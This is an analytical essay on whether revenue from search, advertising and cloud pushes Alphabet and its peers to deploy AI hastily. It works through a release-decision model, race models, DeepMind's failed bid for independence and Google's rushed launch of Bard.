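# Commercial pressure to put AI into existing products quickly: is it a safety risk at Alphabet and similar firms?

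## How search, advertising and cloud revenue can set the pace of AI deployment

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all develop advanced AI models, and all three earn most of their money from products older than those models. Alphabet owns Google, which sells advertising beside its search results, and Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind the Gemini models. Microsoft sells office software and rents out computing power. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and sells advertising on them. These firms can deploy a new model (make it available to users) by adding it to a product that people already use every day. Meta (2026) counted an average of 3.64 billion daily users across its apps in September 2026. Google's Gemini chatbot app has reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

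Critics argue that firms in this position release AI before it is safe enough, because search or advertising income is at stake and a software update can reach an enormous audience. To be testable, the claim needs a comparison. It can be stated as the claim that a parent company, meaning one that owns an AI lab and earns its money mainly from other products, releases AI after less safety work than the same lab would do under a different owner or none. The pressure is a structural incentive, meaning that it comes from a firm's ownership and sources of income, regardless of who runs the firm. Labs of every kind have had bad launches, so a bad launch at Google supports the claim only if there is evidence that the ownership made it worse.

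### What "safety risk" could mean here

People who make this argument often conflate three outcomes. Product harm is damage that a released product does to its users or to third parties, such as false medical advice at the top of a results page. Weaker testing or disclosure means that a firm cuts short its launch review (the internal process that must approve a model or product before release) or publishes late its model card (the public document on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests). Severe risk is the risk of mass harm from a very capable model, for example through help with weapons or loss of control over the system.

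These problems can easily occur separately. A search feature can tell people absurd things even if its underlying model would be of no use to anyone building a weapon. A very capable model can work flawlessly in an office assistant and still be dangerous if misused. A late model card does no harm by itself, but it leaves outsiders unable to check for either of the other problems.

The evidence differs too. Victims and screenshots document product harm, and the date on a model card shows whether it was late. The evidence on severe risk is mostly test results and incidents that stopped well short of mass harm, so anyone who draws a conclusion about severe risk from a botched search feature has to argue that the two are connected.

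### Where the money comes from

The latest quarter for all three companies ran from July to September 2026. ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) gives Alphabet's revenue by line of business. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* gives totals for two new segments, "Agents and Infra" ($76.8bn) and "Devices and Consumer" ($15.5bn), and *Microsoft*, from the French trade outlet ChannelNews, breaks them down by product. 杨's *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (2026) covers Meta's segments.

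| Company | Line of business | Revenue, July–Sept 2026 | Share of company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Google Search and other | $63.4bn | 50% |
| Alphabet | Other Google services (YouTube, ads on partner sites, subscriptions, devices) | $33.0bn | 26% |
| Alphabet | Google Cloud | $30.7bn | 24% |
| Microsoft | Azure (cloud computing) | $33.2bn | 36% |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 cloud (office software) | $27.8bn | 30% |
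| Microsoft | Search and advertising | $6.6bn | 7% |
| Microsoft | Everything else | $24.7bn | 27% |
| Meta | Family of Apps (Facebook, Instagram and others) | $64.2bn | 99% |
| Meta | Reality Labs (headsets and glasses) | $0.4bn | 1% |

Alphabet depends on advertising even more than the table suggests. *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, in Alphabet's annual accounts for 2025, shows that Google Services made an operating profit of $139.4bn. That is more than the $129.0bn the whole company made, because group-level costs and losses at the ventures outside Google reduced the total. But the cloud business is catching up fast, rising from 15% of revenue in 2025 to 24% in the latest quarter. Xinhua puts its quarterly operating income at $11.12bn, up from $3.59bn a year earlier. Cloud now earns more than a quarter of Alphabet's operating income.

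Microsoft took in over $331bn in the year to June 2026, more than $100bn of it from Azure. Search and advertising are a small part of its business, so the idea that a firm rushes to deploy AI to protect its search advertising fits Google but hardly fits Microsoft. Meta gets almost all its revenue from its apps.

### From revenue to haste

The most familiar pressure on Google to deploy AI quickly is the need to defend its search revenue. When someone asks a chatbot which dishwasher to buy instead of searching, Google loses the chance to show them advertisements, even if the chatbot's maker earns nothing from the question. This threat was hypothetical until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, when Google had to start planning for it. Figures on how much search traffic has moved to chatbots are hard to find. *Google Cloud, Gemini power Alphabet earnings as ‘AI now driving real business’*,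 a late-2025 news story reposted by Infinity Compliance, cites an investor's note that Google's losses of search share to ChatGPT had "moderated". This is thin evidence, but it suggests that investors were tracking those losses.

Google has responded by putting AI into Search, with AI Overviews (generated summaries above the links) and AI Mode (a conversational version of Search). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, presents both to investors as a source of growth. In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said of users, "They're coming back to Search more". Search revenue grew by 19% that quarter. It grew by 17% in the next, and in *Q2 2026 earnings call* Pichai (2026) again gave most of the credit to the AI features.

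Growth in Google's Search advertising revenue fell to 12% in the third quarter, although the number of queries grew faster than at any time in five years. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks rose by 8%, down from 11% over the first nine months, while advertisers paid 4% more per click, which together account for the 12%. AI answers may be satisfying people before they reach an advertisement, but this is only a guess, because weaker demand from advertisers would look much the same in the accounts. Either way, Google's management has told investors quarter after quarter that AI keeps people in Search, and if managers believe this, they will be reluctant to delay deploying it.

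Even without a rival, a firm has a reason to add AI to its products if doing so increases engagement. Meta attributes "substantial incremental advertising revenue" to its AI, through "stronger engagement, better recommendations, and more efficient monetization". In the third quarter it showed 10% more advertisements at a 14% higher average price, which accounts for nearly all of its 26% revenue growth. A firm that sells attention profits from any feature that people find hard to stop using, even though such a feature may harm some of them. The danger here comes more from a product's design than from its launch date, because a change that made a chatbot less clingy would also make it less profitable. It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots yet. Meta expects its newer AI investments to take longer to pay off than those in the core business, so for now the money comes from better recommendations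 and better-aimed advertisements.

Business customers rent computing power from Google or Microsoft partly to run AI models, so a cloud provider with a weaker model risks losing a contract that lasts for years. Microsoft has $677bn of contracted business still to deliver, up 73% in a year, and Azure grew by 48%. Google Cloud's revenue doubled. These customers also care about security, which works against the pressure to deploy quickly. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, named "earning trust through agent safety and security" among the reasons for the company's growth. He was promoting Microsoft, but firms don't usually advertise qualities their customers don't care about.

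Spending adds to the pressure on the cloud business. Alphabet put $51.4bn into capital investment in the quarter, and its free cash flow was minus $9.1bn, according to ABC Color. It expects to invest $195–205bn over 2026 and "significantly" more in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, and Rijo reports that its filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments running past 2031. A data centre standing idle while a model waits for approval is a reason to hurry, and so are nervous investors, though money already spent is not. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 9% in after-hours trading on these results. Microsoft's rose by more than 5% after its own results, which ChannelNews attributed partly to relief that the company could fund its AI investments from its own cash.

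Google DeepMind supplies the models for Google's part in this. In August 2026, its co-founder Demis Hassabis called it "the AI engine room of Google" in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contains messages he and Pichai sent to employees.

### The release decision

Each of these routes puts a price on waiting. Suppose that a firm cares only about its own money and has to choose between releasing a model now and finishing its tests first. It releases now if

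w × v > d × L × k

where w is the number of weeks of testing it would skip, v is what it gains from each week of being early, d is the fall in the probability of a serious failure that the tests would bring, L is the total loss from such a failure to everybody, and k is the share of that loss that the firm itself bears. The rest of the loss lands on other people, and economists call it external harm.

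As an invented example, suppose testing takes 8 weeks, each week of delay costs the firm $20m, testing cuts the chance of a serious failure by 5 percentage points, a failure costs $10bn in total, and the firm bears 20% of that. Waiting then costs the firm 8 × $20m = $160m and saves it an expected 0.05 × $10bn × 0.2 = $100m. The firm releases without waiting, although waiting would save society an expected 0.05 × $10bn = $500m. If the firm's share of the failure cost rises to 40% and nothing else changes, its expected saving becomes $200m and it waits. The decision changes when the firm's share passes 32%.

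The $500m does not include what users lose by waiting. If an early release merely moves customers from one firm to another, society loses nothing by waiting, but if the product is useful, users go without its benefits during the delay. In the example, early access would have to be worth more than $500m over the eight weeks, or $62.5m a week, before release became the right choice for everyone. With a billion users, that is about 6 cents per person per week, which is not much, so firms that say users lose out from delay are not simply making excuses. But a firm deciding by the inequality would release at 20% whether or not its users gained anything.

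Real firms also usually have some choice over how much to test. A selfish firm keeps testing until one more week would cost more in delay than it saves in expected losses. With the figures above, a week's delay costs the firm $20m and a failure would cost it $2bn, so it stops once another week of tests would cut the probability of failure by less than 1 percentage point. If it bore the whole $10bn loss, it would keep testing until the reduction fell below 0.2 points. The first week of testing probably catches the most obvious faults, so a hurried firm will tend to drop the tests that look for rare problems, which seems especially worrying for severe risks.

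A figure of $20m a week is 0.4% of Google Search revenue, which was about $4.9bn a week in the latest quarter. The stakes are much higher if managers fear that a late launch would lose customers for good, because permanently losing a thousandth of search revenue would cost around $250m a year.

### Why size does not settle it

A mass product gives a firm a larger v, but it also puts the model in front of more people, so a failure does more damage, and more of that damage comes back to the firm. Suppose the product has N users, the firm gains g per user for each week of being early, and a failure would cost the firm h per user. The firm then releases if N × w × g > d × N × h. N cancels, so on these assumptions a firm with three billion users makes the same choice as a firm with three million. For given values of w and d, that choice depends on how g compares with h.

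There are reasons to expect h to be higher at a big incumbent, meaning a firm with an established, profitable product that a new technology could displace. It could damage a product people trust, and it has more money for courts to take. A start-up worth $1bn that causes $10bn of damage can pay at most a tenth of it. Large firms do sometimes pay. In August 2026 Meta announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general to settle litigation over teen mental health and social media, for up to about $18.59bn. It booked $9.89bn of this in the third quarter, 43% of what its operating income would otherwise have been. The settlement doesn't yield a value for k, because there is no agreed figure for the total harm, and it concerns social media, not chatbots. Such settlements also come years after the decisions that led to them, while an early launch adds revenue by the next earnings call and may bring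 executives a bonus just as soon.

For severe risk the inequality needs a correction, since a firm's owners can't lose more than the firm is worth. Take a company worth $2 trillion, a catastrophe that would cost the world $100 trillion, and tests that cut its probability by one in a hundred thousand (all invented again). The tests are worth $1bn to the world and at most $20m to the shareholders, which is one week of being early in the example above. For a start-up worth $100bn they are worth at most $1m. So the big firm has more reason for care than the small one, and nowhere near enough. (Executives and shareholders would be among the victims of a sufficiently bad catastrophe. That is a reason for care too, though no accountant records it.)

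### Why an incumbent might be slow, and then suddenly fast

Kenneth Arrow gave the classic economic reason to expect incumbents to be slow to innovate. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), he compared an invention's value to a monopolist with its value in a competitive market. The invention partly replaces the profit the monopolist already earns, so the monopolist gains only the difference. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

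Suppose an incumbent earns $100 per user per year from search advertising, and a chatbot that took over the same market would earn $110. A newcomer that captured the market with a chatbot would gain $110 per user, while the incumbent would gain only $10 and so has less reason to rush testing. This replacement effect makes v small for the incumbent in the release inequality.

That calculation assumes the old profit is safe as long as the incumbent does nothing. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped the assumption in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). Suppose a newcomer enters and competition leaves each firm with $45 per user. The newcomer gains $45 by entering, while the incumbent gains $110 − $45 = $65 if it can keep the newcomer out by moving first. The incumbent now has the stronger incentive to move first. Their argument concerned patents, and $65 is too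 high for AI because an early chatbot release can't shut a rival out the way a patent can. But the direction of the change seems right. When a credible rival appears, an incumbent's v jumps from a small number to a large one because the incumbent has an old profit to lose.

If this is correct, ownership and competition each change the other's effect, so asking which one causes the haste is slightly misleading. A lab owned by a search company should deploy AI more slowly than its peers while there is no rival, and might deploy it faster once there is one.

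### A race with no parent company in it

The best-known formal argument that competition erodes AI safety is a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The model doesn't include ownership. In it, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and the AI is safe, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e = 1.

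The results depend on what the teams know. If every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. That gives it a payoff of about s − Δ, against (1 − e) × s if it lets the leader win, so it holds back as long as e × s is no more than Δ. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is large enough. Its safety rises with its lead and falls with the enmity between the teams, to almost nothing in a close race between enemies.

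If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses s = μ/(n × e), again up to a maximum of 1. In both formulas, more teams and greater enmity make disaster more likely. With μ = 1, e = 1 and no information, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity in the two-team case reduces the chance to zero. Making capabilities public raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% for two teams and from 80% to 83% for five, which surprised the model's creators. Teams that can see how close the race is cut more corners on average than teams that can't. These effects are strongest when μ is low, so that willingness to take risks counts for more than skill.

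The model makes restrictive assumptions. It assumes that there is one race with one prize, that nobody can release a half-tested preview to a few thousand users and then withdraw it, and that there are no regulators or courts. It is a poor description of Google adding summaries to its search results. It fits severe risks better, where a first mover might gain something that latecomers can't get back.

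The teams in the model have no parent company, shareholders, advertising business or cloud contracts, yet they still cut corners on safety. Anyone who accepts the model should therefore expect haste at every lab in a close race, and haste at Google DeepMind is not evidence that Alphabet caused it. A parent company could be represented by a higher value of e, the enmity between teams, because a rival's success hurts a lab more if it also reduces the parent's search revenue. But in the derivation, the second team's enmity limits the leader's caution, so a desperate incumbent in second place would make the leading lab less careful even if the leading lab had no parent.

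### Telling ownership from competition

One way to separate the effect of ownership from that of competition is to compare labs with and without a parent company over the same months, when they face the same rivals. If OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no parent, shorten their tests and publish late as often as Google does, competition explains the pattern and ownership adds little. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft's investments in OpenAI are large enough that Microsoft reports its profit both with and without them, and Alphabet owns part of Anthropic. The labs also differ in their founders and in what they sell.

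It would be better to study one lab before and after a change in its ownership or independence, while competition stayed the same. Such changes are rare and tend to happen when competition is also changing.

The timing of releases within a single firm may be more informative. Releases within days of a rival's launch suggest competition. If releases cluster before the parent company's own product events and earnings calls, with no rival launch nearby, the parent's calendar is the more likely cause. Similarly, if a firm gives the same model a shorter review for the product that carries advertising than for a separate app, rivalry between labs can't easily explain the difference, since the rivals are the same in both cases. Internal documents would be the most direct evidence, especially any in which managers gave a reason for overruling a request for more time. Firms seldom publish these documents,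 so outsiders mostly see them through court cases or leaks.

If the argument about incumbents is right, a lab inside a search company should have held back products it could build until a serious rival appeared, then sped up by more than labs with no existing profits to defend. The race model doesn't predict this. An incumbent that rushed before it had a serious rival, or stayed slow after its rivals had launched, would be evidence against the argument.

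## DeepMind's failed attempt to gain independence from Google, 2015–2021

From 2015, DeepMind's founders tried to free the lab from Google's control, or at least to win a legal right to refuse Google certain things. Google ended the talks in 2021. Independence would have allowed the most useful comparison, between the same lab before and after it left its parent. The negotiations still show what the founders wanted to be able to refuse and what Google was unwilling to give up.

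The fullest account is *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis. The make-up of the founders' proposed board, the terms of 2016 and 2018, and the sums of $5bn and $15bn come from Mallaby's interviews, and neither company has published the documents. The outline is better supported, because other reporters, using their own sources, had described long talks, a nonprofit-like structure and Google's refusal years before the book came out.

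### The sale and its ethics board

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could handle intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Google bought the company in January 2014, for $600m according to Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019). DeepMind still had plenty of cash, but Google could offer far more money and computing power. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would give DeepMind both and let it keep running itself.

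One of Hodson's sources described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which DeepMind and Google signed the year before the sale. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, if the lab ever created any, under the control of an Ethics Board, so that Google couldn't take it over unilaterally. Another source told him that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer his detailed questions about the agreement.

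On paper, this agreement let DeepMind withhold AGI, potentially its most valuable creation, from Google. But AGI didn't exist, so in practice DeepMind could refuse very little. A better model for ranking search results or placing advertisements would presumably have fallen outside the agreement, and Google could have used it as it liked. Someone would also have had to decide when a system counted as AGI, and anyone who wanted to release the system would have had a strong reason to argue that it didn't.

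According to Mallaby, the safety board met in August 2015. If Hodson's source described the agreement correctly, the board had no AGI to rule on yet and could do little more than talk. The founders soon sought a stronger arrangement.

### Nine seats

Also in August 2015, Google announced that it would reorganise into Alphabet, a holding company that could own several separate businesses. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to be one of them, as Google's self-driving car project later became. People familiar with the effort have said that Alphabet executives, including chief financial officer Ruth Porat, opposed this. The executives reportedly thought that AI was too strategically important to separate from Google, and that DeepMind had only one customer, Google, while the car business could expect many.

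A separate company inside Alphabet would still have belonged to Alphabet, so the founders also needed a rule about who would make decisions. According to Mallaby, they planned a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

How much this would have let DeepMind refuse depends on the voting rule. Assume that decisions need a simple majority of five and that the DeepMind and Alphabet members each vote as a bloc. Each side then needs two of the three independents. If each independent sides with DeepMind with probability p, regardless of how the others vote, DeepMind wins with probability

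3p² − 2p³

That comes to 50% when p is 50%, 78% when p is 70%, and 22% when p is 30%. Majority voting amplifies whatever leaning the independents have, so the power to appoint and replace them would have mattered more than any single seat. If one independent is absent, the other two can split, leaving the board tied at four votes each. A tie blocks a release if releases need the board's approval, but allows it if the board has to vote to stop it.

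Still, a board like this could have refused far more than the 2014 one. If its powers covered all of DeepMind's work, it could have withheld an ordinary model from Google Search because the tests were unfinished, without anyone having to argue about whether the model was AGI. The founders would have needed to persuade two outsiders, which would have given them less power than a veto but was probably healthier.

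In 2016 the talks produced a term sheet, an outline of a deal for lawyers to turn into a contract. Sundar Pichai, who then ran Google but not yet Alphabet, objected that AI would matter to search and the cloud business. Alphabet's accounts now show that he was right. His objection applied to the central feature of the proposal, a board that could cost Google money by withholding models from Search.

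### Outside money and a "global interest company"

The founders also planned to raise $5bn from outside investors, according to Mallaby. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), he says Hassabis and Suleyman got Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1bn of his own money. Lawyers and bankers worked for three years to persuade Google to let DeepMind become independent.

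With its own investors and no parent, DeepMind could have refused Google anything, including the use of future models. But Google owned the company and didn't have to sell it at any price. The pledge may have been more useful as a threat, since it showed Google that the founders could leave and pay the people who went with them. Hodson thought employees' loyalty was already a large part of Hassabis's power. Many felt closer to him than to Google, and Google would rather have had them working for DeepMind than for Facebook or Apple.

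By 2017 DeepMind's leaders were confident enough to tell staff, at a retreat in Scotland, that they planned to break away. They wanted to become what Mallaby calls a "global interest company". The term has no settled legal meaning, but Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the founders sought, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching.

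As a nonprofit, DeepMind would have had no shareholders who were entitled to its profits or could sack its directors for giving them up. Its board could have refused to build a product, turned down a customer or held a model back for another year of tests, and nobody could have sued it for failing to make money. It is less clear whether the board could have stopped Google from using DeepMind's technology. A company that pays for a lab's research will normally want a licence to the results. If Google had held a licence to everything DeepMind produced, DeepMind could still have refused to do a piece of work, but Google would have decided whether to launch anything DeepMind finished.

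DeepMind and Google never completed a deal, but according to Mallaby, there were terms by 2018 that included $15bn of funding over ten years. Parmy Olson, who wrote the Wall Street Journal report, also believes the founders came close. In Next Big Idea Club's *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, she writes that Google agreed at one stage to let DeepMind become something like a non-governmental organisation. This is hard to reconcile with accounts that Alphabet's executives ruled out a spin-off from the beginning. Perhaps the executives changed their minds twice, or different executives told the founders different things.

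### The end of the talks

While the talks continued, Google took over a part of DeepMind that no agreement protected. DeepMind Health made Streams, an app meant to warn hospital doctors when a patient's condition got worse. In November 2018 Google created its own health division, and five days later it was announced that DeepMind Health would join Google's efforts. Hodson reports that the partner hospitals had three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that nobody would ever link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied that no contract had moved yet and that none would without the hospital's consent. Even so, the episode showed that a subsidiary's promise gives little assurance when its parent can reorganise it.

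By the time Olson's report appeared on 21 May 2021, Google had called off the talks. Hassabis had told DeepMind's staff this on a video call in April, and said that an ethics board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would review DeepMind's research and its uses. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, The Verge's story on the report, identifies the board as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board.

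Under this arrangement, DeepMind could refuse something only if Google's executives agreed. They might have refused a good deal, since a scandal would have hurt Google's reputation and their own. But the founders had spent six years trying to avoid review by people whose employer profits from the launch. DeepMind said publicly that it had explored different structures and still had "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support.

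The fate of the 2014 Ethics Board is unclear, and The Verge notes that Olson's report didn't mention it. Hodson's source had called the agreement solid legal backing for DeepMind's control of AGI, but if the founders had been as confident, they would have had less reason to spend years negotiating a new structure. They may have doubted that the agreement would hold, or decided that a right that took effect only once AGI existed would come too late to be useful.

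### What Google wanted to keep

The other reason Google gave DeepMind was that a nonprofit structure made no sense given how much Google had spent on the lab. DeepMind lost £282m in 2017 and £477m in 2019, and Google covered the losses. Almost any owner would have said the same. Alphabet's directors answer to shareholders and would have struggled to justify giving away a lab the company had bought and funded for years, especially one whose research they expected their main business to need.

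Alphabet was willing to separate AI work that its main business didn't need. In November 2021, six months after the news that the talks had failed, it set up Isomorphic Labs to discover drugs using DeepMind's methods (Kahn, 2021, *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery*). The new company stayed inside Alphabet, so this was a much smaller concession than the one Hassabis had asked for over AGI. But it is consistent with Pichai's objection, because drug discovery didn't threaten search or cloud revenue, and a separate company could find its own customers.

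We can therefore be fairly confident that Google wanted control of DeepMind for commercial reasons. It is harder to infer that Google was in a hurry. Pichai objected in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, when no rival chatbot was taking searches away from Google. In terms of the release inequality, he expected v, the gain from each week of being early, to become large some day, and he wanted the decision to be Google's when it did. Google made little use of its control in the meantime. Hodson found in 2019 that it had not interfered much with DeepMind apart from the health business.

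The refusal mattered for safety mainly because it left no outsider with a vote on DeepMind's releases when the commercial pressure arrived. The case is evidence of who would make release decisions under that pressure. It can't show what they decided, because Google had faced little of it by 2021.

### Would an independent DeepMind have been safer?

There is a decent argument that independence would have made DeepMind more cautious about releasing AI. An independent lab doesn't lose search advertising revenue when a rival launches a chatbot, so it has one less reason to hurry. The directors of a nonprofit can also count harm to strangers at its full value, which means setting k at 100% in the release inequality.

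The lab would still have had to pay its researchers. Spread evenly, $15bn over ten years is $1.5bn a year, more than twice what DeepMind lost in 2019. That probably looked generous in 2018. But DeepMind's British accounts show operating expenses of more than $9.6bn over the five years to 2024, or about $1.9bn a year. The annual payments would therefore have fallen short of the lab's costs before half the grant was spent, unless the lab had other income. At that rate, the $5bn from outside investors would have lasted under three years. Alphabet now spends $15bn on capital investment in less than four weeks.

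All of DeepMind's revenue in those five years, more than $7.8bn, came from other parts of Alphabet. An independent DeepMind would have started out with Google as its only customer and, presumably, its largest funder. If it had refused to give Google a model, it would still have had to ask Google for the next year's money. Finding other customers would have meant releasing products. A lab that spends $1.9bn a year from a fixed sum uses up about $37m every week that it waits, nearly twice the cost of delay in the invented example of the release decision. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, created a for-profit company and made a large deal with Microsoft because it needed money for computing.

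An independent DeepMind would also have had far less money than Alphabet to lose in court after a failure. That would have given it a weaker financial reason to be careful, and a nonprofit's sense of mission would have had to make up the difference.

The three independent directors would have had interests as well. The people best qualified to judge an AI lab tend to invest in AI, work in it or hold strong views about it. Elon Musk invested in DeepMind before the sale and had co-founded a competitor, OpenAI, by the end of 2015. Hoffman, who offered the $1bn, started the chatbot company Inflection AI with Suleyman in 2022. Either could have served as a director in good faith. But an independent director who backs a rival lab gains when DeepMind delays a launch, one who has invested in DeepMind gains when it goes ahead, and neither incentive depends much on whether the model is safe.

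In 2019 Google announced its own advisory council of nine independent members, which Suleyman had spent two years helping to set up. He said in a 2023 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the members had no legal power to block a technology and saw only what the company chose to show them. The council collapsed within about a week, after a campaign against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her past remarks about gay and transgender people. Suleyman considered the campaign a travesty, but he also said that ten years of attempts at outside oversight had failed because "naturally, power doesn't want that."

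His remark may apply to DeepMind too. Its health division had an Independent Review Panel, and one member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight. People familiar with the event told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this, and the panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that its members had unusual freedom because they owed no duty of confidentiality. Still, if Bracken's version is right, the founders wanted outsiders to have binding powers over Google's use of AI but were less keen to give them powers over DeepMind's.

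Around 2019, according to people familiar with the episode, an OpenAI executive proposed over dinner that if either lab came close to AGI, it would tell the other and the two would work together, so that neither would be tempted to cut corners on safety. Hassabis declined, preferring to let DeepMind go ahead alone. He may have had good reasons, such as doubting that OpenAI would keep its side. But *Racing to the Precipice* attributes the danger to the number of teams and the enmity between them, and this was an offer to reduce both. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that "he's so consumed with winning the race", a motive that doesn't require a parent company.

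An independent DeepMind would have swapped one source of pressure for others. That doesn't make it likely that it would have been more dangerous, and any estimate of the net effect is guesswork. Independence would probably have been an improvement if it had come with secure funding from a source that didn't want products in return, but there is no sign that anyone offered that.

### Influence from inside

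Hassabis has come to think that he can do more for safety from inside Google than he could have under a separate legal structure. This view has some merit, because a board that withholds a model controls only its own lab, and Google could have built another model at Google Brain, its other AI group. An executive trusted by the chief executive can influence every launch in the company. Hassabis gained that kind of position in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Brain and put him in charge of the combined group. Google DeepMind (2023) presented the merger as a way to speed up progress as well as to build AI safely.

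That view is also convenient for someone who lost the negotiation and stayed. Such influence lasts only as long as the person has the job and the chief executive listens, whereas a contractual right can continue after either ends. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis handed daily control of the lab in August 2026 to a successor who reports directly to Pichai, and some engineers fear for what remains of the lab's separation from Google. Google disputes that description.

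Hassabis also doesn't seem to think that insiders are enough. In July 2026, a few weeks before he stepped back, he proposed an American-led watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Such a body could block a launch by Google, which DeepMind's founders never won the right to do, and could also block launches by Google's rivals.

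## Google's release of Bard after ChatGPT, 2021–2024

In May 2021, the month after Hassabis told DeepMind's staff that the independence talks had failed, Google presented LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), a chatbot built by Google's own researchers rather than DeepMind's. Google didn't release it then, and in August 2022 it let people try LaMDA only in a few set scenarios, through an app called AI Test Kitchen. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and 111 days later Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public. Google had the same parent and made most of its money from advertising throughout, so the case shows how one company behaved before and after a serious rival appeared.

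### Why Google held LaMDA back

About a week after ChatGPT came out, Google employees asked at a company-wide meeting whether Google was losing its lead because of its caution. Pichai and Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had more to lose than a start-up, because a chatbot's mistakes could damage people's trust in its other products. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, which draws on CNBC's account of the meeting, adds that Dean was particularly worried about bias, toxicity and safety in AI used for search.

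This explanation is well documented, since two executives gave it to their own staff, but it is also the most flattering one. Android Authority's *Google might be hitting the panic button to protect Search from ChatGPT* pointed out that a Google chatbot could cannibalise the company's advertising business, an example of Arrow's replacement effect. Executives would be unlikely to give that reason in public even if it were the main one.

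Hassabis has offered a less calculating explanation. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer* reports that he told the journalist Cleo Abram that DeepMind had systems equivalent to ChatGPT, but its researchers were so aware of the systems' flaws that they didn't realise people would still find them useful. Bureaucracy probably played a part too. A former employee told Bloomberg that Google's engineers had such trouble accessing its best models that they often tried ideas on other companies' models first.

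So only part of the delay came from caution, and any estimate of how much is a guess. That caution also had limits, because a company worried about its reputation guards against mistakes that people notice and blame on it. This worry is a good reason not to launch a chatbot that insults its users, but a much weaker reason to look for subtle bias in the medical information it gives them.

### The code red

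In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red". SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) relays a New York Times report that Google had greatly expanded its efforts to catch up with ChatGPT. Pichai asked Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for advice. They had left their management jobs in 2019 but still controlled the company through their shares, and they helped design and approve the new AI plans, according to TechSpot's *To fight ChatGPT, Google brings co-founders Page and Brin back into service*. Impatient investors could sell their shares but couldn't outvote Page and Brin, who had also controlled Google while it held back LaMDA.

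In January 2023 the New York Times described a slide presentation on Google's new approach. According to the presentation, Pichai had tried to speed up pre-launch product reviews. Through a fast track called the Green Lane, Google pushed the staff who check whether technology is fair and ethical to approve AI projects more quickly. It also planned to find ways for development teams to conduct their own reviews and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

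The slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks, all of which can lead to lawsuits, according to Khaleej Times' *Google calls in the big guns*, a reprint of the New York Times report. Google had also compared its tools for spotting hateful, toxic, sexual or violent content with the results OpenAI reported for its own, and Google's did worse in every category. OpenAI had tested its own tools, so the gap may have been smaller than it looked. Still, Google chose to hurry its reviews when its own analysis showed that its filters performed worse than a competitor's.

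Google planned to hold a chatbot in Search, the product that carries the advertising, to a higher standard than its other products. According to the Deccan Herald's version of the report, the priorities for a demonstration of the Search chatbot were getting facts right, ensuring safety and removing misinformation, while other products had "a lower bar". In May 2023, Fortune (2023) still described Google as wary of tampering with its search engine. The advertising business gave Google a reason to launch a chatbot quickly, but also a reason to keep it well away from Search until it worked. Bard therefore opened on a separate website, and Google called it an "experiment".

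### A telescope and $100 billion

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented its new Bing chatbot. The timing seems deliberate, because Google did something similar five weeks later. After Microsoft announced an event on AI in the workplace, Google scheduled its own news on the subject for two days before it, according to Axios' *Microsoft, Google race to bring generative AI to the office* (2023). A Google employee who worked on AI told Fortune (2023) that the company had accelerated its timelines and was "trying to respond super quickly".

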